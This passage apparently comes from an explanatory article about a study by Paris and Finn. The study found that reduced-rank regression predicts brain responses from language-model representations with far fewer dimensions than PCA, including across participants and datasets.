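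Reduced-rank regression needed only 1–3% of the dimensions, an average of 20 for the podcast, while PCA generally needed hundreds. Some advantage was expected because only reduced-rank regression used the brain recordings to choose its directions. But Paris and Finn also chose directions from the recordings of all participants except one, then tested them on that person. This method still needed far fewer dimensions than PCA, so the advantage did not depend on fitting features unique to one person's brain.

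The result shows that a few directions can predict the brain's response without being among those with the most variance, so the first two principal components of a language model are unlikely to capture them. PCA can still recover the information if enough components are kept. Paris and Finn report a small number of predictive directions in all their models, including the one with random weights, so this small number need not result from learning language.

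Both methods did worse with directions taken from a different dataset than with directions from the same dataset, though reduced-rank regression kept its advantage over PCA. PCA chose its components without using the brain recordings, so its loss must have come from principal axes that changed with the words people heard. A PCA view of a language model therefore depends on the text used to produce the points as well as on the model.
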